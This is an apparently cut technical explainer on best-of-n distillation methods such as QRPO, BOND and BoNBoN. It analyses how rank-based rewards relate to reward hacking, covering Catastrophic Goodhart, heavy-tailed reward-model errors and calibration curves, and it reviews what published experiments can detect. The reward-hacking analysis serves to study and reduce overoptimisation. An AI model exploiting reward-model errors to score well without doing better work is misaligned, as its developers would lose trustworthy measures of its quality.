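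$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du = \beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$$

Taking the logarithm of the tilt then gives the exact log-probability that each answer should have, and QRPO trains the model towards it with a squared loss:

$$\Big(\hat F(y) - \beta\log Z - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big)^2$$

Training should make answers with a quantile above $\beta\log Z$ more likely and all others less likely. This threshold is 0.77 for $\beta$ = 0.1 and 0.95 for $\beta$ = 0.01. Training can use any collection of answers, including old ones or ones from another model, as long as the reference model has also generated a few answers to each prompt for comparison.

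The reward here is F, whereas best-of-n corresponds to $\log F$. For small $\beta$ the difference almost disappears. The tilt then concentrates on the top of the ranking, where $\log F$ is close to $F - 1$, and subtracting a constant from the reward changes nothing. QRPO therefore approximates best-of-n with $n = 1/\beta + 1$. With $\beta$ = 0.1 and n = 11, answers become more or less likely by these factors:

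| Quantile | Best-of-11 | QRPO's target, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.000000001 | 0.001 |
| 0.50 | 0.011 | 0.067 |
| 0.90 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 1.00 | 11 | 10 |

The KL divergence from the best-of-n distribution to QRPO's target is about 0.02 in this case, and 0.0002 for $\beta$ = 0.01. The ratio between the two columns is still enormous for the lowest-ranked answers, but both targets give those answers very little probability.

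Matrenok and colleagues prove a more general result about applying a function to the quantile before training. Suppose two such functions are smooth and strictly increasing, with a finite value and a nonzero slope at the top of the ranking. The KL divergence between their optimal models then shrinks at least in proportion to $\beta$, once $\beta$ is adjusted for the difference in slope. As before, this is because a small $\beta$ concentrates the optimal model on the top of the ranking, where both functions are approximately linear.

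This near-invariance concerns functions of the quantile, whereas the invariance to increasing maps of the raw score is exact and holds for every $\beta$. The result also doesn't establish near-invariance for ordinary reinforcement learning on raw rewards. Normally distributed rewards, for example, are a function of the quantile that rises to infinity as the quantile approaches 1, and the theorem excludes such functions.

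In preliminary experiments, Matrenok and colleagues found that training on $\log F$ gave slightly worse results than training on $F$. They attribute this to the path training takes, since real models don't reach the optimum. They give no figures, so the evidence is only suggestive. Using $\log F$ is also impractical with few reference answers, because many estimated quantiles are zero and $\log 0$ is undefined.

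Their chat experiments used only one reference answer per prompt for one dataset and three for another, and their programming experiments used 20. With a single reference answer, the estimated quantile can only be 0 or 1. For $\beta$ = 0.1, the loss then trains the model to make an answer ten times as likely if it beats the reference answer, and about 2,200 times less likely if it loses. These crude labels are correct on average, because the average of $\hat F$ is exactly F, and the model smooths them out if it learns from many similar cases.

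Estimating the quantile more precisely, with more comparison answers, kept improving results when the reference model had written the training answers. When a stronger model had written them, one to three comparison answers were nearly enough, because its good answers beat most of the reference model's answers.

QRPO's invariance also means that a developer doesn't have to rescale $\beta$ when reward differences get larger. When Matrenok and colleagues moved from chat to programming, they raised the range of $\beta$ for REBEL by a factor of 100. A factor of 10 was meant to make training more cautious, and another factor of 10 was meant to match the larger reward differences. For QRPO, they needed only the factor of 10 for more cautious training.

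Ties can distort the target without affecting the invariance. Suppose 95% of the reference model's solutions to a hard programming problem pass no tests. Because F counts answers that score *no higher*, a solution that passes nothing has a quantile of 0.95. With $\beta$ = 0.03 the threshold is 0.89, so QRPO would train the model to make complete failures about six times as likely. Matrenok and colleagues give a different normalising constant for rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, which in this example would correctly make failures slightly less likely. In their experiments, they treated the share of tests passed as continuous because a typical problem had about 100 tests.

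### Choosing n and the stopping point

All these methods have a setting that determines how far training goes, such as n, $\beta$ or the number of steps. If a developer chooses this setting by the average raw reward, the result depends on the reward's scale again, because a nonlinear change to the scores can change which of two checkpoints from the same run has the higher average.

Matrenok and colleagues chose their models in this way. They saved five checkpoints per run and compared their average rewards on validation prompts, across several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and sources of training answers. They then considered a length-corrected reward, which is also computed from raw scores. Each run would produce the same checkpoints on any reward scale, but the choice among them could change, so the final model isn't fully invariant.

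J-BOND is especially vulnerable to this problem. It doesn't need n to be set in advance and keeps moving away from the reference model for as long as it runs, so choosing when to stop replaces choosing n. Sessa and colleagues picked their best Gemma checkpoints using benchmark results and comparisons with other models, which don't involve the reward model's scale.

A developer who wants to keep the invariance can stop training at a fixed number of steps, a fixed KL divergence or a fixed average log quantile. In the continuous case, the average log quantile of best-of-n winners is −1/n, so a model that reaches −0.05 does about as well by this measure as best-of-20.

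The table below lists the methods that train on selected answers and those that train on estimated quantiles. "Any" means any strictly increasing map of the scores, even a different one for each prompt. The last column assumes that the developer fixes the settings and the stopping point without looking at raw rewards.

| Method | What it reads from the reward | Maps that leave the target unchanged | Maps that leave the implementation unchanged |
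|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on winners | Which of n answers is best | Any | Any |
| BoNBoN | The best and the worst of n answers | Any | Any |
| REBEL | The difference between two raw rewards | Shifts; rescaling if η is retuned | Shifts; rescaling if η is retuned |
| WIND, exact comparisons | Which of two answers wins | Any | Any |
| Variational best-of-n, counting | The share of M reference answers that score lower | Any | Any |
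| Variational best-of-n, fitted curve | The raw reward, through a curve | Any | Shifts and rescaling, after refitting |
| BOND, counting | The best of n answers, and a count out of 16 | Any | Any |
| BOND, learned quantile model | The best of n answers, and comparisons with reference answers | Any | Any |
| J-BOND | The better of two anchor answers, and whether the model's answer loses to both | Any | Any |
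| QRPO | The share of reference answers that score no higher | Any | Any |

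## Can ignoring the scale prevent reward hacking in theory?

Best-of-n implicitly maximises the reward $\log F$. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this reward is "more robust to reward hacking compared to standard RLHF", because it depends only on ranks and because its concave shape puts more weight on avoiding bad answers. They give no proof, and they don't claim that best-of-n distillation is immune to reward hacking.

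In theory, ignoring the reward's scale can partly prevent reward hacking. Using only ranks limits the damage from scores that are absurdly high but rare. But it doesn't correct ranking errors among the highest-ranked responses, and best-of-n increasingly selects from those responses as n grows.

### What ranks protect against

Suppose that a reward model has a glitch and gives an enormous score to any answer that ends in a certain string of symbols. The reference model writes such an answer once in a million attempts. Best-of-n can return one only if at least one of the n candidates has the glitch, which happens at most n times in a million. The same argument works for any answer:

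$$\pi_n(y) \le n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The bound holds for groups of answers too.

The exponential tilt has no such bound. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, point out that it can raise an answer's probability by a factor that is exponential in the reward. Let all other answers have the same score, and set $\beta$ to 1:

| Lead of the glitch over other answers | How often best-of-16 returns it | How often the exponential tilt returns it |
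|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.0016% | 0.0003% |
| 10 points | 0.0016% | 2.2% |
| 20 points | 0.0016% | 99.8% |

With a lead of 1 point, the tilt is safer than best-of-16. But its safety depends on the size of the error, while best-of-16 gives the same result in every row.

The bound applies to the target of distillation, and a trained model may exceed it. If the winners share some feature with the glitch, the model may learn that feature and produce the glitch more often than the target does. Repeating the process also loosens the bound, because each perfect round of best-of-2 can double the glitch's probability. After twenty rounds, n is about a million and the glitch wins 65% of the time.

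### Catastrophic Goodhart

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove an extreme version for KL-regularised reinforcement learning. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and ask whether a KL penalty keeps the error under control.

A KL penalty can fail to prevent reward hacking if error makes the proxy reward *heavy-tailed*, which means that the probability of exceeding a high score falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, suppose the reference model's proxy reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for $t$ of at least 1. Its average reward is 1.5, and it scores above 10,000 once in a trillion attempts. If a trained model does so once in a thousand attempts and otherwise behaves like the reference model, its average reward is about 16.5,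 because those answers average 15,000 points. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.02.

A higher threshold produces the same gain with even less KL divergence. If one answer in 100,000 scores above a million, the average again rises by about 15, and the KL divergence falls to 0.0003. Making a rare answer more common adds KL divergence in proportion to the *logarithm* of its rarity, and with a heavy tail that logarithm grows more slowly than the score. A model can therefore earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, while its true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will always find such a model, since that depends on how the training runs.

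Quantile rewards prevent this kind of reward hacking. If one answer in a thousand moves to the very top of the ranking, the average of $F$ rises by at most 0.001, however high the answer's raw score is. At a KL divergence of 0.02, no model can have a win rate above about 56%. The reward $\log F$ can't exceed zero, so no answer can earn a huge reward under it either. Kwa and colleagues themselves note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem. The bound has to apply to each answer's reward, because if only the average is bounded, a rare answer with a huge score can still dominate it.

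It is less clear that this exploit threatens current reward models. The same researchers had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores looked roughly normal, and a normal distribution has light tails. They also ran an adversarial search for strings with very high scores. The best one scored only 1.9 points above the average, so using it in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by about 0.02. The language model was so unlikely to write it that even this would require a KL divergence of 13. The search couldn't cover all possible strings, and future reward models may have heavier tails.

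But Gao, Schulman and Hilton found plenty of overoptimisation with learned reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the reward model's errors depend on the true quality, so optimising for a large error also tends to produce worse text. Using only the ranks of the rewards gives no particular protection against this.

Quantile rewards don't prevent another failure described in their paper. Suppose someone keeps only answers whose proxy reward is above some threshold, instead of training with a KL penalty, and then raises the threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the remaining answers returns to that of the reference model. Keeping everything above a threshold is the same as keeping a top share of the ranking, so no monotone transformation of the scores changes the result.

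Using ranks does make this failure require a much larger KL divergence. Best-of-n needs about a trillion candidates before it regularly returns one-in-a-trillion answers, and its KL divergence is then about 27. In the example with raw rewards, a KL divergence of 0.02 was enough.

### True reward and the calibration curve

The effect of n on the true reward depends only on the calibration curve $Q(u)$, which is the mean true reward of answers at quantile $u$ of the proxy reward. If the proxy ranked answers perfectly, $Q$ would never decrease as $u$ increases.

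In the continuous case, the winners of best-of-n have density $n u^{n-1}$ at quantile $u$. Averaging $Q$ over them gives the expected true reward of best-of-n:

$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du$$

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) starts its analysis of reward hacking in best-of-n from this identity. The proof uses only the ranking of the answers. Applying a strictly increasing map to the scores leaves every answer at the same quantile, so it changes neither $Q$ nor $V_n$. If the true reward falls as n grows, the scale of the scores is therefore not the cause, and changing the scale can't prevent the fall.

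Suppose that the proxy works well for most answers but that the top 5% are worthless, perhaps because they have found a way to fool the reward model. Let $Q(u) = u$ below 0.95 and 0 above. Then

$$V_n = \int_0^{0.95} u\cdot n u^{n-1}\,du = \frac{n}{n+1}\,0.95^{\,n+1}$$

Since repeating best-of-2 multiplies n by two each time, six perfect rounds of best-of-2 distillation lead to n = 64:

| Rounds of best-of-2 | n | Win rate according to the proxy | Share of worthless answers | Mean true reward |
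|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 10% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 4 | 80% | 19% | 0.62 |
| 3 | 8 | 89% | 34% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 16 | 94% | 56% | 0.39 |
| 5 | 32 | 97% | 81% | 0.18 |
| 6 | 64 | 98% | 96% | 0.04 |

The proxy's win rate rises in every round, but the true reward peaks after two rounds, and by the fourth the model is worse than before training. The n-fold bound still holds, but it is useless here because 64 times 5% is more than 100%.

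The concave logarithm doesn't prevent this either. It steers the model away from answers with a low *proxy* reward, but the worthless answers have a high one, so their $\log F$ is close to its maximum of zero. The shape helps slightly, because $\log F$ puts less weight than $F$ on the answers with the highest proxy reward. At the KL divergence of best-of-8, a tilt with $F$ as the reward has a mean true reward of 0.53, compared with 0.56 for best-of-8.

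### What the scale changes for ordinary training

Whether best-of-n is *more* robust than standard training depends on the scores that standard training would use. The rows of the table below have the same ranking, with the same worthless 5% at the top, and differ only in the spacing of the scores. In each row, $\beta$ is chosen so that the exponential tilt has the same KL divergence as best-of-4.

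| Spacing of the proxy scores | Best-of-4 | Exponential tilt | Share of worthless answers under the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced from 0 to 1 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 22% |
| The same, but the top 5% score 100 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 43% |
| Evenly spaced up to the median, almost equal above it | 0.62 | 0.65 | 10% |

The conjecture is right in cases like the second row. Because the worthless answers have enormous scores, nearly all of the tilt's KL divergence comes from making them more likely, and the tilt ends up below the reference model's 0.45. Best-of-4 does much better at the same divergence.

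The tilt does slightly better in the third row. A developer who distrusts the highest scores can compress them so that the tilt puts little extra weight on the very highest. This doesn't work for best-of-n, which picks the top answer however small its lead. The invariance protects best-of-n from a badly chosen scale, but also keeps it from benefiting from a well-chosen one.

### How often the true reward can turn

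In the example, the true reward rises and then falls. To see when it must behave like this, consider adding one more candidate. The new candidate changes the result only if it beats the best of the first n. It then adds whatever $Q$ gains or loses between the old winner's quantile and its own. The probability that this jump crosses a given level $u$ is $u^n(1-u)$, since the old winner has to be below $u$ and the new one above it. So

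$$V_{n+1} - V_n = \int_0^1 u^n(1-u)\,dQ(u)$$

where $dQ(u)$ is the change in $Q$ at $u$. The weight $u^n(1-u)$ is largest at $u = n/(n+1)$. The fifth candidate therefore mostly tests the curve around the 80th percentile, and the hundredth tests it around the 99th.

Now suppose that $Q$ is single-peaked, rising up to some quantile $u^*$ and falling after it. As n grows, the weight on the falling part grows relative to the weight on the rising part. Once adding a candidate stops helping on average, adding more can't help either, so $V_n$ is single-peaked in n. Gui, Shao and colleagues also prove more generally that $V_n$ never has more turning points than $Q$, though it can have fewer.

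Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) had earlier stated a broader theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. For any bounded true reward, they say, the curve either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. The four possible patterns are steady improvement, reward hacking, immediate decline, and "reward grokking", in which the true reward falls before it rises.

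The theorem is too broad, because its four patterns are a complete list only if $Q$ changes direction at most once. In one counterexample, $Q$ is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and in the top 0.1%, and 0 everywhere else, so $V_n = 0.9^n - 0.5^n + 1 - 0.999^n$. The true reward rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 around n = 45, and rises again to 0.63 at n = 1,000.

If $V_n$ has a single peak, a developer can stop at the best n. Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds where the derivative of $V_n$ is zero. In the example with the worthless top 5%, the peak is at n = 3.9, which rounds to 4. They also built a similar case from 60,000 answers to a single prompt by reversing the relation between proxy and true reward for the highest scores. The true reward again rose and then fell. Finding the peak requires true rewards for a sample of answers,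 because $Q$ can't be estimated from the proxy scores alone.

### Which errors spoil the top of the ranking

The worthless 5% were an assumption. To see which kinds of error would produce a curve like that, suppose that half of the answers are right, with a true reward of 1, and half are wrong, with a true reward of 0. The proxy reward is the true reward plus a random error. An answer with a proxy reward of 10 is then either right with an error of 9 or wrong with an error of 10. The probability that it is right depends on how much rarer an error of 10 is than an error of 9.

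| Type of error | Score 1 | Score 3 | Score 5 | Score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 62% | 92% | 99% | 99.99% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 64% | 75% | 68% | 60% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 if right and 2 if wrong | 69% | 45% | 2% | 0% |

Each entry is the probability that an answer with the given score is right. With Gaussian errors, each extra point of error reduces the error's likelihood by a larger factor than the last, so an extreme score is very strong evidence of a right answer. With Laplace errors, each extra point reduces the likelihood by the same factor, so the probability that the answer is right stays the same for all scores above 1. The Student-t distribution has a heavy tail, so an error of 100 is hardly less likely than one of 99, and at a score of 100 the probability that the answer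 is right is back down to 51%.

Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for any bounded true reward with independent errors. As n grows, the true reward slowly approaches its maximum if the errors are Gaussian, and levels off above the reference model's average if they are Laplace. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the true reward eventually returns to that average, so if selection ever helps, there is a best finite n. When right and wrong answers are equally common, the true reward peaks at n = 5 for Student-t errors with 1 degree of freedom, at 11 for 3 degrees and at 22 to 24 for 5 degrees. Tripling the size of the errors lowers these peaks but barely changes the n at which they occur.

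In the limit, none of these independent errors pushes the true reward below the reference model's average. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which extra optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

Errors that depend on an answer's quality can produce the strong form even without heavy tails. In the last row of the table, right answers score a point higher on average, and a right answer beats a wrong one 67% of the time. But wrong answers have noisier scores, so they get nearly all the extreme ones, and best-of-n ends up returning wrong answers almost every time. This is far worse than choosing at random. A reward model could plausibly behave like this if bad answers are also rare in its training data. In a simulation by Gui, Shao and colleagues, where noise was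 largest for bad answers, the true reward began to fall even though the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

Noise can do damage even when it isn't largest for bad answers. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, only middling answers have noisy scores, and the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. The highest scores still go to middling answers, so strict selection brings the true reward back to the average.

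Dependence between the true reward and the proxy's error can also be harmless. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies a true reward and an error that are jointly Gaussian and may be correlated. If the true reward varies more than the error, selecting for a higher proxy reward keeps raising the true reward, even though the correlation between the proxy and true rewards among the selected answers shrinks to zero. A weak correlation among the selected answers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the proxy is being hacked.

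### Heavy-tailed on which scale?

In these results, "heavy-tailed" describes the error on the particular scale where the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error. Changing the scale afterwards can hide the heavy tail or create one, without changing which answers best-of-n picks.

For example, a logistic function maps scores with Student-t errors into the range from 0 to 1. This bound prevents catastrophic Goodhart in KL-regularised training, but best-of-n still peaks at n = 11 when the errors have 3 degrees of freedom. Conversely, taking the exponential of scores with Gaussian errors makes them heavy-tailed. That exposes KL-regularised training to catastrophic Goodhart, while best-of-n keeps improving with n as before.

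A histogram of the proxy scores therefore can't show whether best-of-n is safe. When answers are either right or wrong, a test that doesn't depend on the scale is to compare the share of wrong answers near the top of the ranking with their share overall. If the share of wrong answers rises towards the top, $Q$ falls there.

The choice of scale can also make a result look different from what it means for selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors go with low true rewards and strict selection drives the true reward to zero, its minimum. They find that it falls *faster* when the error has a lighter tail, which is surprising. Their formula for the average true reward of answers that score above a threshold $m$ is approximately

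$$\left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{b-1}$$

where $\eta$ is the smallest possible error and a larger $b$ means a lighter tail. But in their model, the share of answers that score above $m$ is approximately the same expression. The top 1% therefore have an average true reward of about 0.01, whatever $b$ is, compared with 1 for all answers. A lighter tail makes the true reward fall faster per point of score, but not per step up the ranking, and best-of-n only takes steps up the ranking.

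### Errors too rare to notice

Under the n-fold bound, errors that affect only the top share $\delta$ of the ranking can change the mean true reward by at most $n\delta$ times the range of the true reward. A small n therefore limits the harm to users, but it also makes the errors hard to detect in testing.

Suppose the top-scoring 0.1% of answers are worthless. Best-of-16 returns one of them 1.6% of the time, which a developer could easily miss. Ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 return one 64% of the time. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that measuring the curve up to some n cannot rule out a later decline. If even a tiny share of the errors are heavy-tailed and the rest are Gaussian, the true reward eventually falls back to the average. This is a particular concern for J-BOND, which has no fixed n.

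Huang and colleagues derive a guarantee from the n-fold bound. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward over the reference model's answers. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so the mean squared error among the winners is at most $n\varepsilon^2$. The winners' average proxy reward therefore overstates their average true reward by at most $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ on a scale from 0 to 1, this bound is 0.2 for n = 16. For n = 400 it is 1, which rules nothing out because two rewards on this scale can't differ by more than 1.

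The invariance helps here because the winners are the same for every strictly increasing map of the proxy, so the guarantee holds with the smallest $\varepsilon$ that any such map achieves. A single outlying score of 1,000 would make the original $\varepsilon$ very large, but a map that brings that score close to the others removes this effect, even if nobody applies the map in practice.

The guarantee can't be much stronger in general. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n loses about $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$ of true reward, up to logarithmic factors. If one answer in 400 is worthless but gets a perfect score of 1, and all other scores are correct, then $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and best-of-400 returns a worthless answer 63% of the time.

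They attribute the problem to n controlling two things at once. A larger n gives more chances to draw a good answer, but n is also the only control over how far selection goes into the unreliable top of the ranking. They propose a method called inference-time pessimism, which has a separate setting for caution. It accepts a candidate with a probability proportional to how far its reward lies above a cutoff. For a fixed level of caution, drawing more candidates can't push the true reward below a guaranteed level. But the acceptance rule uses the size of the reward, so the method gives up the invariance to get that guarantee.

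## What have tests of distilled models for reward hacking found?

In theory, using only the ranks of rewards protects a model from some errors in the reward but not others. Experiments on trained models could show which errors matter in practice. So far, experiments with BOND, variational best-of-n, BoNBoN and QRPO mainly show that distilled models can get high rewards without drifting far from the original model. Few of these experiments could have detected reward hacking, and none shows whether ignoring the reward's scale reduces it.

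### What each kind of test can detect

Reward hacking is a gap between the proxy reward and the true reward, so a test for it has to measure something besides the proxy. The most common plot in this literature isn't such a test, because it shows the average score from the reward model used in training against the KL divergence from the reference model. A model can raise this score by exploiting the reward model's errors as well as by writing better answers.

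A method with a higher curve can even produce worse answers. In the earlier example, where the top 5% of answers are worthless but all score 100, the exponential tilt reaches an average proxy reward of about 43, compared with about 19 for best-of-4 at the same KL divergence. The tilt would look better on the plot, but its true reward is 0.27, compared with 0.62 for best-of-4.

Other tests bring in outside information, but each has blind spots:

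| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward against KL divergence | How efficiently training raises the score | Every error in the reward model |
| A second reward model | Errors that only the first model makes | Errors that both models share |
| A simulated true reward | Any gap between the proxy and the simulated truth | Differences between the simulated truth and human judgement |
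| Answer length | Padding | Every other exploit |
| Benchmarks with known answers | Lost knowledge or reasoning ability | Flattery, padding and anything else the benchmark doesn't grade |
| Human comparison | Errors that nobody anticipated | Errors that people don't notice |

A second reward model usually reveals only part of the amount by which the first overstates an improvement. Suppose that true quality has a variance of 1, that each reward model adds an error with a variance of 1, and that the two models share half of that error variance. If everything is normally distributed and selection raises the first model's average score by 1 point, the second model's average rises by 0.75 points and true quality by only 0.5. The first model overstates the gain by 0.5 points, but the gap between the two models is only 0.25 points. Two models that were trained on the same comparisons may share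 more of their errors than that.

The simulated true reward is the "gold" model from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 study of overoptimisation. Gold scores take almost no effort to collect, so researchers can track the true reward through its whole rise and fall. But the study came before BOND and the related distillation methods.

Human judgements are much more expensive. If people prefer one model's answers 55% of the time, it takes about 400 judgements to put that result two standard errors from an even split. A curve with ten points would need thousands of judgements. The comparisons between training methods below use only models or automatic tests as judges.

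### BOND's results on the training reward

BOND's first experiments, on news summaries from the XSum collection, reported the average reward, the log quantiles and the divergences from best-of-n, all of which depended on the training reward. That reward measured only whether the article supported the summary, so a model that learned to copy one bland sentence from each article could have done well on every measure.

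Sessa and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on conversational prompts. They compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm, at $\beta$ values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The REINFORCE results depended heavily on $\beta$. J-BOND's reward rose throughout training while its KL divergence grew roughly linearly, and it reached a higher reward than every REINFORCE run at the same KL divergence.

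At a given KL divergence, no model can have a higher average training reward than the exponential tilt, which is REINFORCE's target. If J-BOND lies above REINFORCE on this plot, REINFORCE must have fallen short of its optimum, so J-BOND's advantage can't be due to a better target. The plot is therefore evidence that J-BOND is easier to optimise, but it doesn't show whether J-BOND's reward is harder to exploit.

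Two other comparisons in the paper have the same limitation. J-BOND had a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than the simplified version of variational best-of-n, and equal weights on the forward and reverse divergences worked best of the five weightings tested. All of these variants use only ranks, and the training reward model scored them all.

### Outside checks on the Gemma models

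The conference version of the BOND paper also reports tests that don't use the training reward. Gemini, a separate Google model, compared the trained models' answers with those of three models from the French company Mistral. It graded each comparison from −1.5 ("much worse") to 1.5 ("much better"). The researchers also ran four benchmarks:

| Test | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade against Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
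| Average grade against Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Average grade against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.6% | 31.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.4% | 54.2% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 26.8% | 28.0% |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 53.3% | 54.1% |

J-BOND's advantage is consistent, as the paper says. The paper also calls it significant, but the differences in Gemini's grades are very small, and the paper gives neither error bars nor the number of prompts. If individual grades have a standard deviation of about 1 and the two models' grades vary independently, a difference of 0.02 takes about 20,000 prompts to reach two standard errors. Grading both models on the same prompts would reduce that number, but probably not to a few hundred.

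The GSM8K result is stronger because the test set has 1,319 problems, which makes the gap of 8.8 points more than four standard errors. J-BOND is therefore unlikely to have gained its reward by sacrificing more mathematical ability than REINFORCE did. However, the table doesn't include the reference model, so we can't tell whether J-BOND improved the model's mathematics or REINFORCE damaged it.

These tests are also limited because the researchers evaluated several checkpoints from each method and reported only the best. Reward hacking typically appears as a rise in quality followed by a fall, and picking the best checkpoint hides the fall. This is a serious gap for J-BOND, which has no natural stopping point. Publishing the same scores for every checkpoint would have shown whether quality eventually declined.

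According to the 2024 preprint by Sessa and colleagues, Google also used J-BOND to fine-tune released models: the 2B and 7B versions of Gemma 1.1, the 2B and 9B versions of RecurrentGemma, and CodeGemma 1.1, a model for programming. The preprint also reports that the 7B version of Gemma 1.1 outperformed Mistral 7B v0.2 in safety and instruction following. The conference version omits this passage. The releases show that J-BOND was practical enough for real products. But Gemma and Mistral differ in far more than their last stage of training, so the comparison is weak evidence about J-BOND itself.

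### Film reviews and a larger judge

The comparison between variational best-of-n and ordinary PPO is cleaner because both are trained with PPO and differ only in their objective.

In their first experiment, Amini and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews. They took the first few words of 5,000 reviews as training prompts and tested on 512 others. Each method had 32 or 33 runs with different strengths of regularisation. The researchers then asked which runs lay on the *Pareto front*, meaning that no other run had both a higher score and a lower KL divergence. The methods' shares of the front were as follows:

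| Method | When the score is the average reward | When the score is the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| PPO on the raw reward | 33% | 4% |
| DPO | 10% | 42% |
| BoNBoN | 7% | 4% |

PPO's share of the front drops from 33% to 4% even though the models, prompts and sentiment classifier are the same. The ranking of the methods therefore depends partly on whether success means a high average reward or a high win rate. Variational best-of-n does well on both measures, but the shares don't show how large the differences are, because a method can hold half of the front while being only slightly better than its rivals.

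The classifier that supplied the training reward also did the scoring, so the experiment can't detect reward hacking. It would also be a weak test of the invariance, because the reward is a probability between 0 and 1 and can't produce the huge outlying scores that using ranks protects against best.

The second experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts, did use a separate reward model for evaluation. It had 6.9 billion parameters, while the one used for training had 2.8 billion. The training posts came only from two forums about relationships, and half of the test posts came from other forums. Best-of-n and variational best-of-n both used n = 100, and PPO used $\beta$ = 0.05. The researchers sampled from each trained model at four temperatures. A lower temperature makes a model choose its most likely words more often.

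Best-of-n had the highest win rates and average rewards at every temperature. Variational best-of-n clearly beat PPO at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 but was about equal to it at 0.75 and 1. DPO and BoNBoN were competitive only at the two lower temperatures, and their average rewards at high temperatures fell close to or below the reference model's. Most methods performed about as well on unfamiliar forums as on the training forums.

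These results are evidence against severe hacking of the smaller reward model. If the distilled model had mainly learned to exploit errors specific to that reward model, the larger one would not have preferred the distilled model's summaries so often. The results on other forums also suggest that the gains weren't specific to relationship advice.

But the test uses only one strength of optimisation, so the results would look the same if the true reward had peaked at n = 20 and fallen part of the way back by n = 100. The paper plots the results against temperature, not KL divergence, so we also don't know whether variational best-of-n and PPO had moved equally far from the reference model. Setting a similar $\beta$ doesn't ensure this, because $\beta$ trades off KL divergence against raw rewards in PPO and against $\log F$ in variational best-of-n.

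The two reward models also both belong to the Pythia family and were built for the same summarisation task. One of the paper's sample summaries shows an error that such reward models can miss. The post being summarised describes a couple who spend their evenings watching series and playing games. The best-of-n summary adds "having sex", which the post never mentions, and breaks off mid-sentence. The larger reward model gave it 7.14 points, more than the reference model's summary (5.83) or PPO's (4.88). A human reader would probably have noticed the error, though one example can't show how common such errors are.

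### Win rate against length

Length is a useful warning sign of reward hacking because reward models often give longer answers higher scores and length is easy to measure. Gui and colleagues used it to test BoNBoN on single-turn dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. They started from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and used n = 8. The baselines were DPO and IPO, a related method with a squared loss. They trained each baseline on both the original pairs of answers in the datasets and the same best-and-worst pairs as BoNBoN.

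BoNBoN reached a high win rate with little change in average length, while DPO and IPO nearly doubled the average length at settings with a comparable win rate. The estimated KL divergence didn't reflect these differences well, so a developer who monitors only the KL divergence could miss a change in length that users would notice. Making BoNBoN's target gap five times larger or smaller generally either lowered the win rate substantially or changed the length much more.

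This study used an off-the-shelf reward model as the ground truth. The same model ranked the eight answers, relabelled the original pairs and judged the final models. Unlike the gold-model design, this setup had no imperfect proxy between the training data and the judge, so the win rate can't reveal reward hacking. The only signs of unwanted side effects are the length results and the KL divergence.

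A win also only means that an answer beats the reference model's. When asked whether the world is flat or round, the reference model replied that it is most commonly viewed as flat. The BoNBoN model improved on this by mentioning evidence that the world is roughly spherical, but its answer still wasn't good, because it began by saying that the world is "flat to a great extent".

The length result doesn't support the idea that ignoring the reward's scale helps, either. DPO and IPO also learned only which of two answers ranked higher, so every method in the comparison ignored the size of the rewards, and the difference must come from something else. Gui and colleagues attribute it to the extra fine-tuning term in BoNBoN's loss.

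### QRPO and length bias

Matrenok and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. They trained 225 models with each of four methods: QRPO, REBEL, DPO and SimPO (a variant of DPO that corrects for length). Most runs started from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters or a Mistral model with 7 billion. The chat training prompts came from the Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback datasets, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored the answers.

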